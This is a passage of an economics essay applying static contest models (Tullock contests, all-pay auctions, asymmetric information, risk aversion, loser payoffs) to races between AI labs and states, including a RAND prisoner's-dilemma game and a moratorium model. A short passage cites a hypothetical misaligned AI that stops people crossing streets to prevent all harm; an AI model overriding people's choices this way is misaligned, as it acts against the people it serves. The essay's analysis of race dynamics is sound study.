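# Do static contest models fit AI rivalry? Uncertain prizes, catastrophe risk and unknown technologies

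## What a static contest model assumes

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get that spending back if they lose. It grew out of Gordon Tullock's work in 1967 and 1980 on rent-seeking, the money and effort that interest groups spend to win favours from government. Economists have since applied the same mathematics to lawsuits, elections, wars and patent races. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples that closely resemble the AI case: drug companies that invest billions although only the first to invent gets the exclusive right to sell, and bitcoin miners who use computing power for a chance at each reward.

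Over the past decade, researchers have applied contest models to artificial intelligence. Companies and governments are spending heavily on a technology whose leader might gain a great deal, and some of the people who build it think a hasty winner could gravely harm everyone. In the simplest contest models, which are static, all rivals choose their efforts once, at the same time, and one of them then wins a prize. These models are easy to solve and give precise predictions about spending, but whether those predictions hold for AI depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

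### The parts of a contest

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, builds every contest from the same few parts. Each rival chooses an effort, which can be money, hours, soldiers or anything else that is costly and improves its odds. The prize has some value to each rival, and a cost function gives the cost of each level of effort. The contest success function converts everyone's efforts into each rival's probability of winning. A rival's expected payoff is its probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. The probability can also be read as a share of the prize, which suits a market that several firms divide between them.

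To predict what rivals will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no rival gains by changing only its own choice. Identical rivals would all do better than in equilibrium if they agreed to spend nothing and draw lots for the prize, since each would still have the same chance of winning. But if everyone else spends nothing, a rival can win for sure by spending a tiny amount, so the agreement would have to be enforced.

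### Tullock's formula, step by step

The most widely used contest success function is Tullock's. If there are n rivals and rival i spends x_i, its probability of winning is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 0 effort makes no difference and the winner is a matter of luck. At r = 1 the contest is a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket. If one of two rivals puts in twice as much effort as the other, it wins two times in three at r = 1, four times in five at r = 2, and about 94 percent of the time at r = 4. Only the ratio of efforts matters, so if both rivals double their effort, their chances stay the same. This property is one reason economists like the formula, but they also dispute it, since other formulas depend on the difference between efforts.

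The equilibrium takes three steps. Suppose the prize is worth V to every rival and one unit of effort costs one unit of money. Take a single rival who spends x, and write A for the sum of the other rivals' efforts, each raised to the power r. This rival's expected payoff is

V · x^r / (x^r + A) − x

First, the rival keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly as much expected prize money as it costs. In calculus terms, the derivative of the winnings equals 1:

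V · r · x^(r−1) · A / (x^r + A)² = 1

Second, the rivals are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which all of them spend the same x. Then A equals (n − 1)x^r, and x^r + A equals n·x^r. Put these into the condition and the powers of x cancel, all but one:

V · r · (n − 1) / (n² · x) = 1

Third, solve for x:

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Each rival wins with probability 1/n, so its expected payoff is V/n minus that effort.

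Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100. At r = 1, each spends 25 and wins half the time, so each expects 50 from the prize and keeps 25 after costs. To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose one rival raises its spending to 30 while the other stays at 25. Its chance of winning rises to about 54.5 percent, but its expected payoff falls to 24.5. If it cuts its spending to 20 instead, its expected payoff falls to 24.4.

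At r = 2 each rival spends 50, so together they spend the whole prize of 100 and each expects to gain nothing. The prize and the rivals' desire for it are the same as at r = 1, but a one percent rise in effort now adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning instead of a quarter. Rivals therefore raise their spending until the extra chance is no longer worth the money.

The formula stops working above r = 2. At r = 3 it would have each rival spend 75 for an even chance at 100, an expected loss of 25, and a rival can always do better than that by spending nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed what happens instead. An equilibrium still exists, but the rivals choose their efforts at random, and on average they never spend more than the prize is worth. This cleared up a puzzle from the laboratory. The economists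 Millner and Pratt had run the contest in 1989 with an 8-dollar prize and r = 3. The formula predicted that each person would spend 6 dollars, and the average was 3.34. Participants had not failed to grasp the game, as Baye and colleagues found: the prediction was wrong, and the results fitted the correct equilibrium. (The experiment also let people add to their spending over a short interval, so it was not quite a static contest.)

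A related limit applies when there are more than two rivals. For any r above 1, the expected payoff in the formula turns negative once n exceeds r/(r − 1). Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, prove that no more than that number of rivals can be active in equilibrium. At r = 1.5 the limit is three, and a fourth identical rival would stay out. The number of active labs a static model allows therefore depends on how decisive the contest is, even before the cost of chips is considered.

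### The all-pay auction and the tournament

As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain, however small its lead, and everyone pays. No pair of fixed bids can be an equilibrium, because the loser would always want either to edge ahead or to drop out. Two rivals for a prize of 100 instead draw their bids at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings equal the bid, and the same holds for any other bid in that range. Each rival spends 50 on average and expects no net gain.

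In a rank-order tournament, luck enters through each rival's performance, which is its effort plus a random disturbance. The rival with the best performance wins the top prize. Economists have used this model mostly to study promotions and bonuses inside firms. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) treats Tullock's contest, the all-pay auction and the tournament as the field's three canonical models.

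### Reading AI rivalry as a contest

In most models of AI rivalry, the rivals are companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier labs, the firms that build the most capable systems, competing for commercial leadership. The rivals can also be states, above all the United States and China, or a mix of companies and states.

Effort is whatever a rival can add to get ahead, including researchers and compute (chips, data centres and electricity). A lab divides its compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, and a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. This leads to the assumption, called the safety–speed trade-off, that devoting resources to safety, or holding back for its sake, lowers a lab's chance of winning.

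Many models treat speed itself as the effort, which is convenient but leaves out how resources become speed. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent reaches the finish after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the lab's stock of compute keeps growing.

Sabotage means spending effort or resources to lower a rival's performance instead of raising one's own. Examples would include a cyberattack on another lab's training run or a government cutting a rival state off from advanced chips. Stealing a rival's model is different because it improves the thief's performance without lowering the victim's absolute performance.

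The prize, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the hardest part to define. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as an intelligence that nobody could tell apart from a human's and that applies to all problem solving, unlike a "narrow" system that only plays chess or recommends products. Gan sets a higher threshold, a system that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and treats the prize as the commercial leadership that comes with getting there early. A state might care more about military advantage, so the rivals may not all have the same prize in mind.

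Misalignment and catastrophe also have no counterpart in Tullock's model. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Naudé and Dimitri borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system designed to prevent all harm to people might stop them from crossing the street because there is always a small chance of an accident. The cause would be an omission by its designers, not malice. A catastrophe is an outcome, such as loss of control over a misaligned AI, that destroys the prize and harms every rival. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any one lab wipes out every lab's stakes.

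Naudé and Dimitri were among the first to model the pursuit of AGI as what they call an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses. Two teams invest in research, and the one that invents AGI gets 1 while the other gets 0. Unlike in an all-pay auction, the bigger spender can lose. A team that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability a·x / (b + x + y), where a caps the team's chance of winning and b reflects how hard the research is for that team. The two teams' chances need not add up to one, so the race can end without AGI.

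Each team in the model tries to maximize its chance of winning while at least breaking even on average. If a unit of effort costs c, the team with the larger value of a/c − b enters and the other stays out. Suppose c is 1 and b is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.5 for the weaker. The stronger team invests 0.5, wins half the time and breaks even. The weaker team would lose money at any level of investment. Naudé and Dimitri concluded from this that the number of serious competitors would never be very large.

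That conclusion depends heavily on the teams' objective. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, as firms in economic models usually do, its investment in the same example drops to about 0.08, and the weaker team enters and invests about 0.32. Naudé and Dimitri also analyse this variant and one that adds a second prize for a useful system short of AGI. The second prize raises investment because teams have to work for it as well.

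Their paper opens with the danger that teams in a hurry will skimp on safety and build an AGI that is hostile to human welfare. In the basic model, though, the winner receives a prize of 1 whether or not its AGI is friendly. Friendliness matters only later, in a proposed tax that rises with the AGI's unfriendliness. The model is still useful for explaining who would enter a race, but it cannot show how teams would behave if winning might also ruin them.

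### Six assumptions

Static contest models differ in their details, but the standard ones share a set of assumptions that AI rivalry puts under strain.

1. Everyone knows what the prize is worth. V is a single number in Tullock's formula, and effort is proportional to it: if every rival comes to think the prize is worth twice as much, every rival spends twice as much. Estimates of what AGI would be worth differ by far more than a factor of two.

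2. The winner takes all. The loser gets nothing, so the value of the prize and the gap between winning and losing are the same number. In a market where the second-best lab also has customers, they come apart.

3. The prize survives the contest. Efforts decide who gets V and have no effect on whether there is any V left to get. In a race that can end in catastrophe, they may affect both.

4. Everyone knows the contest success function, including its shape and the value of r. In the worked example above, going from r = 1 to r = 2 doubled spending and wiped out both rivals' gains. Nobody has measured r for a race to AGI, which has not yet had a winner.

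5. Everyone knows the sabotage technology, the rule that links a given amount of sabotage to the damage it does to a rival's performance. Tullock's contest leaves sabotage out altogether, and static models that include it usually write the rule down as a known formula. An attacker who has never tried to disrupt a large training run has no such formula to hand.

6. There is one simultaneous move. Each rival picks its effort without seeing what the others have done, and gets no chance to answer. AI companies release new models several times a year, read each other's announcements, and can change their plans the following week.

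## When nobody knows what the prize is worth

In the simplest case, the general formula for equilibrium effort in Tullock's model still works when the prize is uncertain, with its average value in place of V. Suppose two rivals compete at r = 1 for a prize that is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, and neither has any information about which. Suppose also that both are risk-neutral, which means they care about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. Each rival's expected winnings are then its chance of winning times 100, the average value of the prize, so each spends 25, the same as for a certain prize of 100. Likewise, two companies that both see one chance in ten of a prize worth 1,000 should spend as much as two companies that are certain of 100.

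Better information would not change average spending either, provided both rivals get it. If they learn the value before choosing, each spends 50 when the prize is worth 200 and nothing when it is worthless, which averages 25 again. Aiche, Einy and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Information in Tullock Contests* for any number of equally informed rivals at r = 1, as long as each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Information can lower average effort if each unit costs more than the last, as it might for a lab that has to pay extra for each additional chip. Suppose x units of effort cost x² in money. Rivals who don't know the value then each put in about 3.5 units, while rivals who know it put in 5 units or none, an average of 2.5. Average spending is 12.5 each in both cases, but the informed rivals get less effort for the money because they spend it all when the prize is valuable,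 and the extra units are more expensive.

### When one rival knows more

Suppose one rival learns whether the prize is worth 0 or 200, while the other still knows only the odds. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) showed that the uninformed rival can be more likely to win. *Informational Aspects of Conflict* (Wärneryd, 2010) gives formulas for a prize with two possible values. Under these formulas, the informed rival spends 44.4 if the prize is worth 200 and nothing if it is worth 0. The uninformed rival spends 22.2 either way and wins two times in three.

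Those wins are worth only 50 on average, half of what the ignorant rival would have guessed beforehand. It wins every time the prize is worthless, because the other stays out, but only one time in three when the prize is worth 200. Auction theorists call a similar problem the winner's curse. If every bidder bids its own estimate, the winner is probably the one who overestimated. A rival who understands this cuts its spending in advance, here from 25 to 22.2, as if the prize were worth about 89. It still expects to gain 11.1, while the informed rival expects to gain 44.4. Together they spend less on average than they would if both knew the value or neither did.

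This gives both rivals a reason to buy information. If neither knows the value, each expects to gain 25. A rival that investigates alone raises its expected gain to 44.4 and leaves the other with 11.1. If the other investigates too, both expect 25 again, minus the cost of investigating.

In the all-pay auction experiments of *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, participants spent more on average than the equilibrium predicts. When the prize had a value common to everyone, they often spent more than its average value to someone who had won it, so they could expect to lose money. A company with a finance department may do better than these laboratory subjects, but the equilibrium should not be taken as a forecast.

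The ignorant rival's better odds also depend on the kind of contest. Wärneryd (2013) found in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* that the informed and the ignorant rival win equally often in an all-pay auction. In a larger field, the informed rival can have the better odds. Aiche and colleagues give an example with eight rivals, only one of whom knows whether the prize is worth 1 or 2. The informed rival wins about 13.1 percent of the time and each of the others about 12.4 percent. With some technical qualifications, a rival who knows more than another still expects to gain at least as much in larger fields.

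So far the prize has been worth the same to every rival. It may be worth more to one than to the other, perhaps because one has a better way to sell what it builds. Suppose it is worth 50 to one and 150 to the other, and both know this. The first spends 9.4 and the second 28.1, a total of 37.5, compared with 50 when both value the prize at 100. The rival that values the prize more discourages the other, so it doesn't need to spend as much itself. If each rival knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be 50 or 150, it spends 10.9 when that value is low and 32.8 when it is high. Expected total spending is 43.75, the same as if both values were public. Wärneryd cautions that very few cases of this kind can be solved, so this equality may not hold in general.

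Hurley and Shogren (1998), in *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information*, studied a one-sided version in which one rival does not know how much the other values a fixed prize. The uninformed rival spends less as this uncertainty grows, which lowers its average odds of winning.

All of these results may depend on a feature of Tullock's formula that Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call suppression. When the higher-spending rival adds effort, the next unit of effort from the other rival does less to raise its own chances of winning. Sorokin and Matros show that this holds in Tullock's contest for every value of r. They also build a two-player contest in which a single parameter can switch suppression to empowerment, where the leader's effort makes the trailing rival's effort more effective. One of their examples is research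 that leaks out through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs.

The rivals are unsure of each other's costs, which is mathematically equivalent to being unsure of each other's values. This private uncertainty lowers expected effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. Someone trying to maximize effort would withhold information from the rivals under suppression and publish it under empowerment. If ideas pass between AI labs as easily as they do in that example, Tullock's model would predict the wrong direction for the effect.

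### Rivals who dislike risk

A company that has staked its survival on one technology is unlikely to be risk-neutral. A risk-averse rival, one who would take a sure 100 over a gamble worth 100 on average, will not necessarily spend less. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, found that risk aversion has an indeterminate effect on spending to win a prize.

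This is because risk aversion affects effort in two opposite ways. Effort is a certain expense for an uncertain gain, which discourages a cautious rival, but it also lowers the chance of losing, which encourages one. *Risk aversion and prudence in contests* (Sahm, 2017) gives an example in which the two effects cancel exactly. A risk-averse rival who cares only about the mean and variance of its outcome faces a risk-neutral one, and each spends a quarter of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, which is where the variance is highest, so a little more effort barely changes it. Risk aversion therefore doesn't affect how much the cautious rival spends.

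Prudence, the tendency to mind a gamble more when one is poorer, usually determines whether risk aversion lowers effort. Effort makes a rival poorer whether it wins or loses, so a prudent rival holds back. Sahm shows that more risk aversion lowers effort in a contest between two identical rivals if more prudence comes with it. In most experiments risk-averse people do spend less, and Sahm suspects that prudence is the cause, since the two traits tend to go together. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) extends the comparison with risk-neutral rivals to contests between unequal rivals. It shows that prudent rivals put in less total effort than risk-neutral ones as long as none of them has a better than even chance of winning.

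The effect of risk aversion can reverse when losers lose little. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that under limited liability, which caps what a loser can lose, the more risk-averse rival always has the better chance of winning. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* reports a similar reversal for contests in which only the winner pays. In such a contest between two identical rivals for a prize of 100, each commits 33.3 if they are risk-neutral. If each instead values money by its square root, a standard way to model risk aversion, each commits 50. Extra effort reduces only the winner's gain, and a risk-averse rival will give up part of a large gain to make winning more likely. A startup that spends its investors' money may be closer to this case than an established firm that spends its own.

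Risk aversion can also give the model more than one equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley describe ten identical risk-averse rivals competing for a prize of 1. In one equilibrium, all ten spend 0.056 each. In another, three spend 0.184 each and the other seven spend nothing. Total spending is nearly the same, but the model does not predict whether ten labs will be active or three. They also found that when rivals in a large field differ in their attitudes to risk, competition tends to drive out the more cautious ones. The firms still racing would then be a poor guide to attitudes to risk across the whole industry.

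In the contests above, the risk lies in who wins, but the value of the prize can also be risky, even for rivals who are certain to get a share of it, such as firms dividing a market of unknown size. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2016) shows that risk-averse rivals then spend less than they would for a sure prize of the same average value. Suppose two rivals will divide a market worth 0 or 200 at even odds, and each is cautious enough to swap such a gamble for a sure 57. (This makes the common assumption that attitudes to risk don't change with wealth.) Each spends about 13, compared with 25 for a sure market of 100. The paper also shows that making an already risky prize riskier is certain to lower effort only under an extra condition, because very prudent rivals may work harder for a larger share as a cushion.

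### Prizes that nobody wins, and prizes that effort changes

A race to AGI might have no winner because AGI proves too hard to build. *Comparative Statics of Contests and Rent-Seeking Games* (Nti, 1997) analyses a family of contests, including patent races, in which no one may win the prize. Each rival spends more when the prize is more valuable, and less when there are more rivals or the discount rate (the rate at which a payoff loses value with delay) is higher.

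The simplest way to let everyone lose is the one Naudé and Dimitri used, a constant at the bottom of the formula, as if nature had bought some of the lottery tickets:

p_i = x_i / (s + x_1 + x_2)

With a prize of 100 and s = 25, each of two rivals spends about 21.7, and the chance that nobody wins is about 37 percent. If the prize instead had a fixed 37 percent chance of not existing, its expected value would be 63 and each rival would spend about 16. Rivals spend more in the first case because their effort reduces the chance that nobody wins, as well as each other's chances. So how much a lab spends when it doubts it will ever reach AGI depends a good deal on whether it thinks the goal is impossible or merely difficult. With the prize still at 100, neither rival spends anything if s is 100 or more.

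Effort can also change how much there is to win. Hirshleifer remarked that a fuller economic model would typically let the value of the prize depend on what the rivals do. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, let the prize grow with the rivals' total effort. Each rival's effort then helps the others by enlarging the prize and harms them by lowering their chances of winning. Total effort could therefore be too high or too low, and Chung found that it is too high.

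Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 20 times the square root of total effort. The rivals' combined gain is largest when their total effort is 100, because beyond that point another unit of effort adds less than one unit to the prize. The prize is then worth 200, which leaves 100 after subtracting effort. In equilibrium, two rivals put in a total of 225, which creates a prize of 300 but leaves only 75. They go past 100 because extra effort also wins each rival a larger share of the existing prize. If companies that compete in AI enlarge the market for everyone, the race could produce more than a coordinated effort would and still leave the companies worse off.

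Total effort may also shrink the prize, for instance when competition drives prices down. If each unit of effort reduces a prize of 100 by half a unit, two rivals spend 16.7 each instead of 25. In the extreme case, the rivals' choices make a catastrophe more likely, which brings in harms that no rival counts as part of the prize. Konrad and Schlesinger found that risk aversion always reduces spending meant to enlarge the prize, but can raise or lower spending meant to win it.

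### What the AI prize is

All these models assume that rivals know what kind of thing they are competing for, even if they don't know its value. That is doubtful for AI. A company could reach Naudé and Dimitri's threshold of human-like AGI well before Gan's higher one, and neither definition specifies whether the winner gets a profitable product, a lasting commercial lead or strategic dominance over other countries.

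*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise by RAND, an American policy research institute, in which participants' beliefs about AGI strongly affected their advice. In six runs of the same scenario, they played advisers to the US president. They first learned that China had begun a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would mean bypassing the government's normal processes. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding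 with it. Because this was a role-play, it is better evidence of how officials might reason than of what governments would spend.

The participants' uncertainties correspond to different models. The company knows more about its own system than the government does, so its claim to have reached AGI fits a model in which one side is better informed. Nobody knows whether a lead would last. If everyone is equally unsure, risk-neutral rivals can average over the possibilities, but if the lead doesn't last, the loser also keeps something. The Chinese programme might fail to reach AGI in 12 months or ever, so the prize may go to nobody.

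Rivals who disagree over whether the prize is commercial or strategic could value it very differently. Suppose one expects a product market and values winning at 100, while the other expects lasting military superiority and values it at 1,000. If both know these valuations, the first spends about 8 and the second about 83, and the second wins ten times in eleven. Their total of 91 is much closer to the 50 they would spend if both valued the prize at 100 than to the 500 if both valued it at 1,000.

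It is less clear what happens if they don't know it. Economists usually model this with a method from the game theorist John Harsanyi, which lets rivals have different private information but assumes that they all know the probabilities from which it was drawn. Wärneryd points out that this covers only a small, manageable part of what people can be ignorant about. Rivals who mean different things by AGI may not agree on any such probabilities. Suppose each of the two rivals above assumes that the other values the prize as it does. The first then spends 25 and the second 250. Given their own valuations of the prize, the first would have done better to spend nothing and the second to spend about 133.

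## When the loser keeps part of the prize

A company that comes second in AI can still sell its models, and a country that comes second can still use the technology. If L is what the loser receives, a rival's expected payoff in Tullock's model becomes

p_i · V + (1 − p_i) · L − x_i = L + p_i · (V − L) − x_i

A rival gets L whether it wins or loses. Effort only improves its chance of getting the extra V − L, which is the prize spread. The formula for equilibrium effort therefore still works with V − L in place of V, as long as every loser gets L:

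x = r(n − 1)(V − L) / n²

With r = 1, V = 100 and L = 60, two rivals each spend 10, compared with 25 when the winner takes all, and each expects 70 after costs instead of 25. Two rivals who would get 1,000 from winning and 960 from losing also spend 10 each, although the prize is far more valuable.

L can be negative too. Suppose the winner could subjugate the loser, who would value that outcome at −100. The spread is then 200, so each rival spends 50 and expects to end up 50 worse off than if there had been no race. Dropping out doesn't help, because the other rival would then certainly win. A government that fears this outcome may spend much more than the benefits of AGI alone would justify.

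The formula assumes that a loser gets L however little it spent. This is doubtful for a company, which has to build a model before it can sell it. If the loser's share depends on how close it comes to the winner, spending raises L as well as the chance of winning, and a small spread discourages spending less.

A larger L also gives a lab less reason to risk a catastrophe that leaves every rival with nothing. Suppose a lab can raise its chance of winning a prize of 100 from 50 to 60 percent by cutting corners on safety. If the winner takes all, the lab's expected prize rises from 50 to 60, so the gamble is worthwhile as long as the added risk of catastrophe is below 16.7 percent. If the loser keeps 60, the expected prize rises only from 80 to 84, and the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4.8 percent.

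Part of that drop comes from the smaller gain and part from the larger stake. With V = 70 and L = 30, the lab has the same 50 at stake as in the winner-take-all race but gains only 4 by cutting corners, so the most risk it will accept is 7.4 percent. Raising both payoffs by 30 leaves the gain at 4 but gives the lab more to lose, which lowers the limit to 4.8 percent.

### A race between two countries

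In their RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the same idea to a game between two countries. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets B, which covers whatever it gains by adopting AGI later.

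If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons in the wrong hands and war between great powers.

Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and each extra point of probability is worth A − B. It therefore pays to accelerate if

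(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A = 100, B = 60 and x = 0.3. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 40 = 8. The table gives a country's expected payoff for a cost below 8 and a cost above it.

| The country's own pace | c = 5, other at baseline | c = 5, other accelerates | c = 15, other at baseline | c = 15, other accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 67 | 80 | 57 |
| Accelerated | 83 | 75 | 73 | 65 |

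At c = 5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 75 instead of the 80 they would get if both kept to the baseline. At c = 15 it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does. Both keeping to the baseline and both accelerating are equilibria, and both countries prefer the first.

The loser's share can determine which game the countries play. If B were 0 instead of 60, the left-hand side would be 20, and a cost of 15 would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma.

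A coordination game can still end in a race. At c = 15, a country that holds back gains 7 if the other does the same and loses 8 if the other accelerates, so holding back is worthwhile only if it is at least 53 percent confident that the other will too. The confidence it needs is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is close to 100 percent when c is only slightly above the threshold and 10 percent when c = 80. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for the countries to verify each other's actions.

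In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone. Both countries bear the full c as soon as one accelerates, so the other adds no danger by joining. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also treat c as independent of A and B, which leaves out the larger stake described above. If a catastrophe destroys the prize, raising B should raise c as well. Neither country would want to accelerate if followers could learn so much from the leader's work that B exceeded A.

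### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause.

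A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is the prize spread, and it plays the same role as "enmity" in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A catastrophe gives both states −C. C may be larger than 1, so the loss from a catastrophe can be greater than the gain from a safe win.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

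P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, and σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a given lead matters. The formula is logistic and depends on the difference between the rivals' capabilities, not their ratio.

Each state also has a safety level s, which is the chance that its superintelligence would be safe if it won. Pausing means s = 1. Racing means s = 0.85, so a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. In return for the risk, racing against a state that pauses gives the racer a boost of

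B = (1 − s)/σ

A boost of B raises the racer's chance of winning from P to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)). (This B is unrelated to the second mover's payoff in the RAND game.) At σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, which raises an evenly matched racer's chance from 50 to 82 percent.

If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, the state does best to pause when

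C ≥ sW/(1 − s) · (e^B − 1) · (1 − P) − 1

P is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

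If the loser keeps 60 percent of the prize, so that W = 0.4, the thresholds fall to about 0.04 and 2.9. A mutual pause would then be stable even if a catastrophe were hardly worse than ending up with nothing.

A fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when the states are unequal. Suppose W is 1 again and the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. At C = 2.5, the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, since this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. So a frontrunner that pauses can make racing more attractive to the state behind it.

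Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt makes a pause easier. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, and σ measures how little a lead counts. The result is better read as showing that a race is easier to pause when a lead counts for less.

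The results depend even more on what a pause means. When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, with the same odds as before and no risk of catastrophe, as in a slow and perfectly careful race. Suppose instead that a moratorium meant nobody built superintelligence, and that W is 1. A state that broke the moratorium alone would be sure to get there first, and its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. If each state valued a world without superintelligence at 0, it would gain by breaking the moratorium until C reached 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the original model. If each valued that world at 0.5, the threshold would be 2.3. The case for a literal moratorium is therefore weaker than the published thresholds imply, unless states are fairly content with the world as it is.

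Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them whether any government would consider a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as a victory is good. Roussel and colleagues themselves see little room for a moratorium at present.

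### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Opponents of a moratorium often reason as if it were. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They also cite Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who hold that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best if both show restraint.

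Judging by the two models, which label applies seems to depend on how a government weighs the extra danger from accelerating against the extra chance of winning the spread. An estimate of the total risk from AI, however high, can't settle the question by itself, because a government that considers AGI very dangerous can still be in a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes that any AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, whoever builds it and however fast, then its own haste adds nothing to the danger. In the RAND game, c is then 0 and the government should accelerate.

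The governments also need to roughly agree on c. Suppose that, in the RAND example, one government puts c at 15 and the other at 5. The second accelerates whatever the first does. The first would have preferred mutual restraint, but it accelerates too, because it expects 65 from accelerating and 57 from holding back. One confident government is enough to start the race, and if each is unsure what the other believes, both may race even though neither wants to.

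The label does change which kind of agreement could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when the other complies, so a treaty has to punish cheating. In a coordination game, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply, so inspection may be enough.

The models differ on whether one country does any good by holding back alone, because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters. In the RAND game, if one country accelerates, AGI becomes dangerous for everyone, even if the cautious country gets there first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a state that pauses removes the danger whenever it wins. This second assumption fits a world in which the first superintelligence prevents any others. If the loser can still build an unsafe system, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge it might, the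 winner's caution protects less.

### Whether a lead lasts

Both models take the spread as given, but its size depends largely on how long the winner stays ahead. Suppose exclusive possession of the best system is worth 100 a year. If the other side catches up after three months, the spread is about 25. If it never catches up, the spread is 2,000 at a 5 percent interest rate. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, each of two rivals would spend about 6 in the first case and 500 in the second.

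*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, models when a lead closes and when it grows. A leading bloc and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have. Imitation and catch-up investment tend to close these gaps. The gaps are widened by large-scale use of AI, which generates lessons that improve it, by better AI, which encourages wider use, and by the resulting income, which pays for more hardware.

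If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations describe the gaps in technology and use:

change in technology gap = λ_x · (technology gap) + β · (use gap)

change in use gap = ρ · (technology gap) + λ_z · (use gap)

A negative λ_x means the technology gap would close by itself. At −0.14 a year, for example, it would halve in about five years. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much better technology spreads use.

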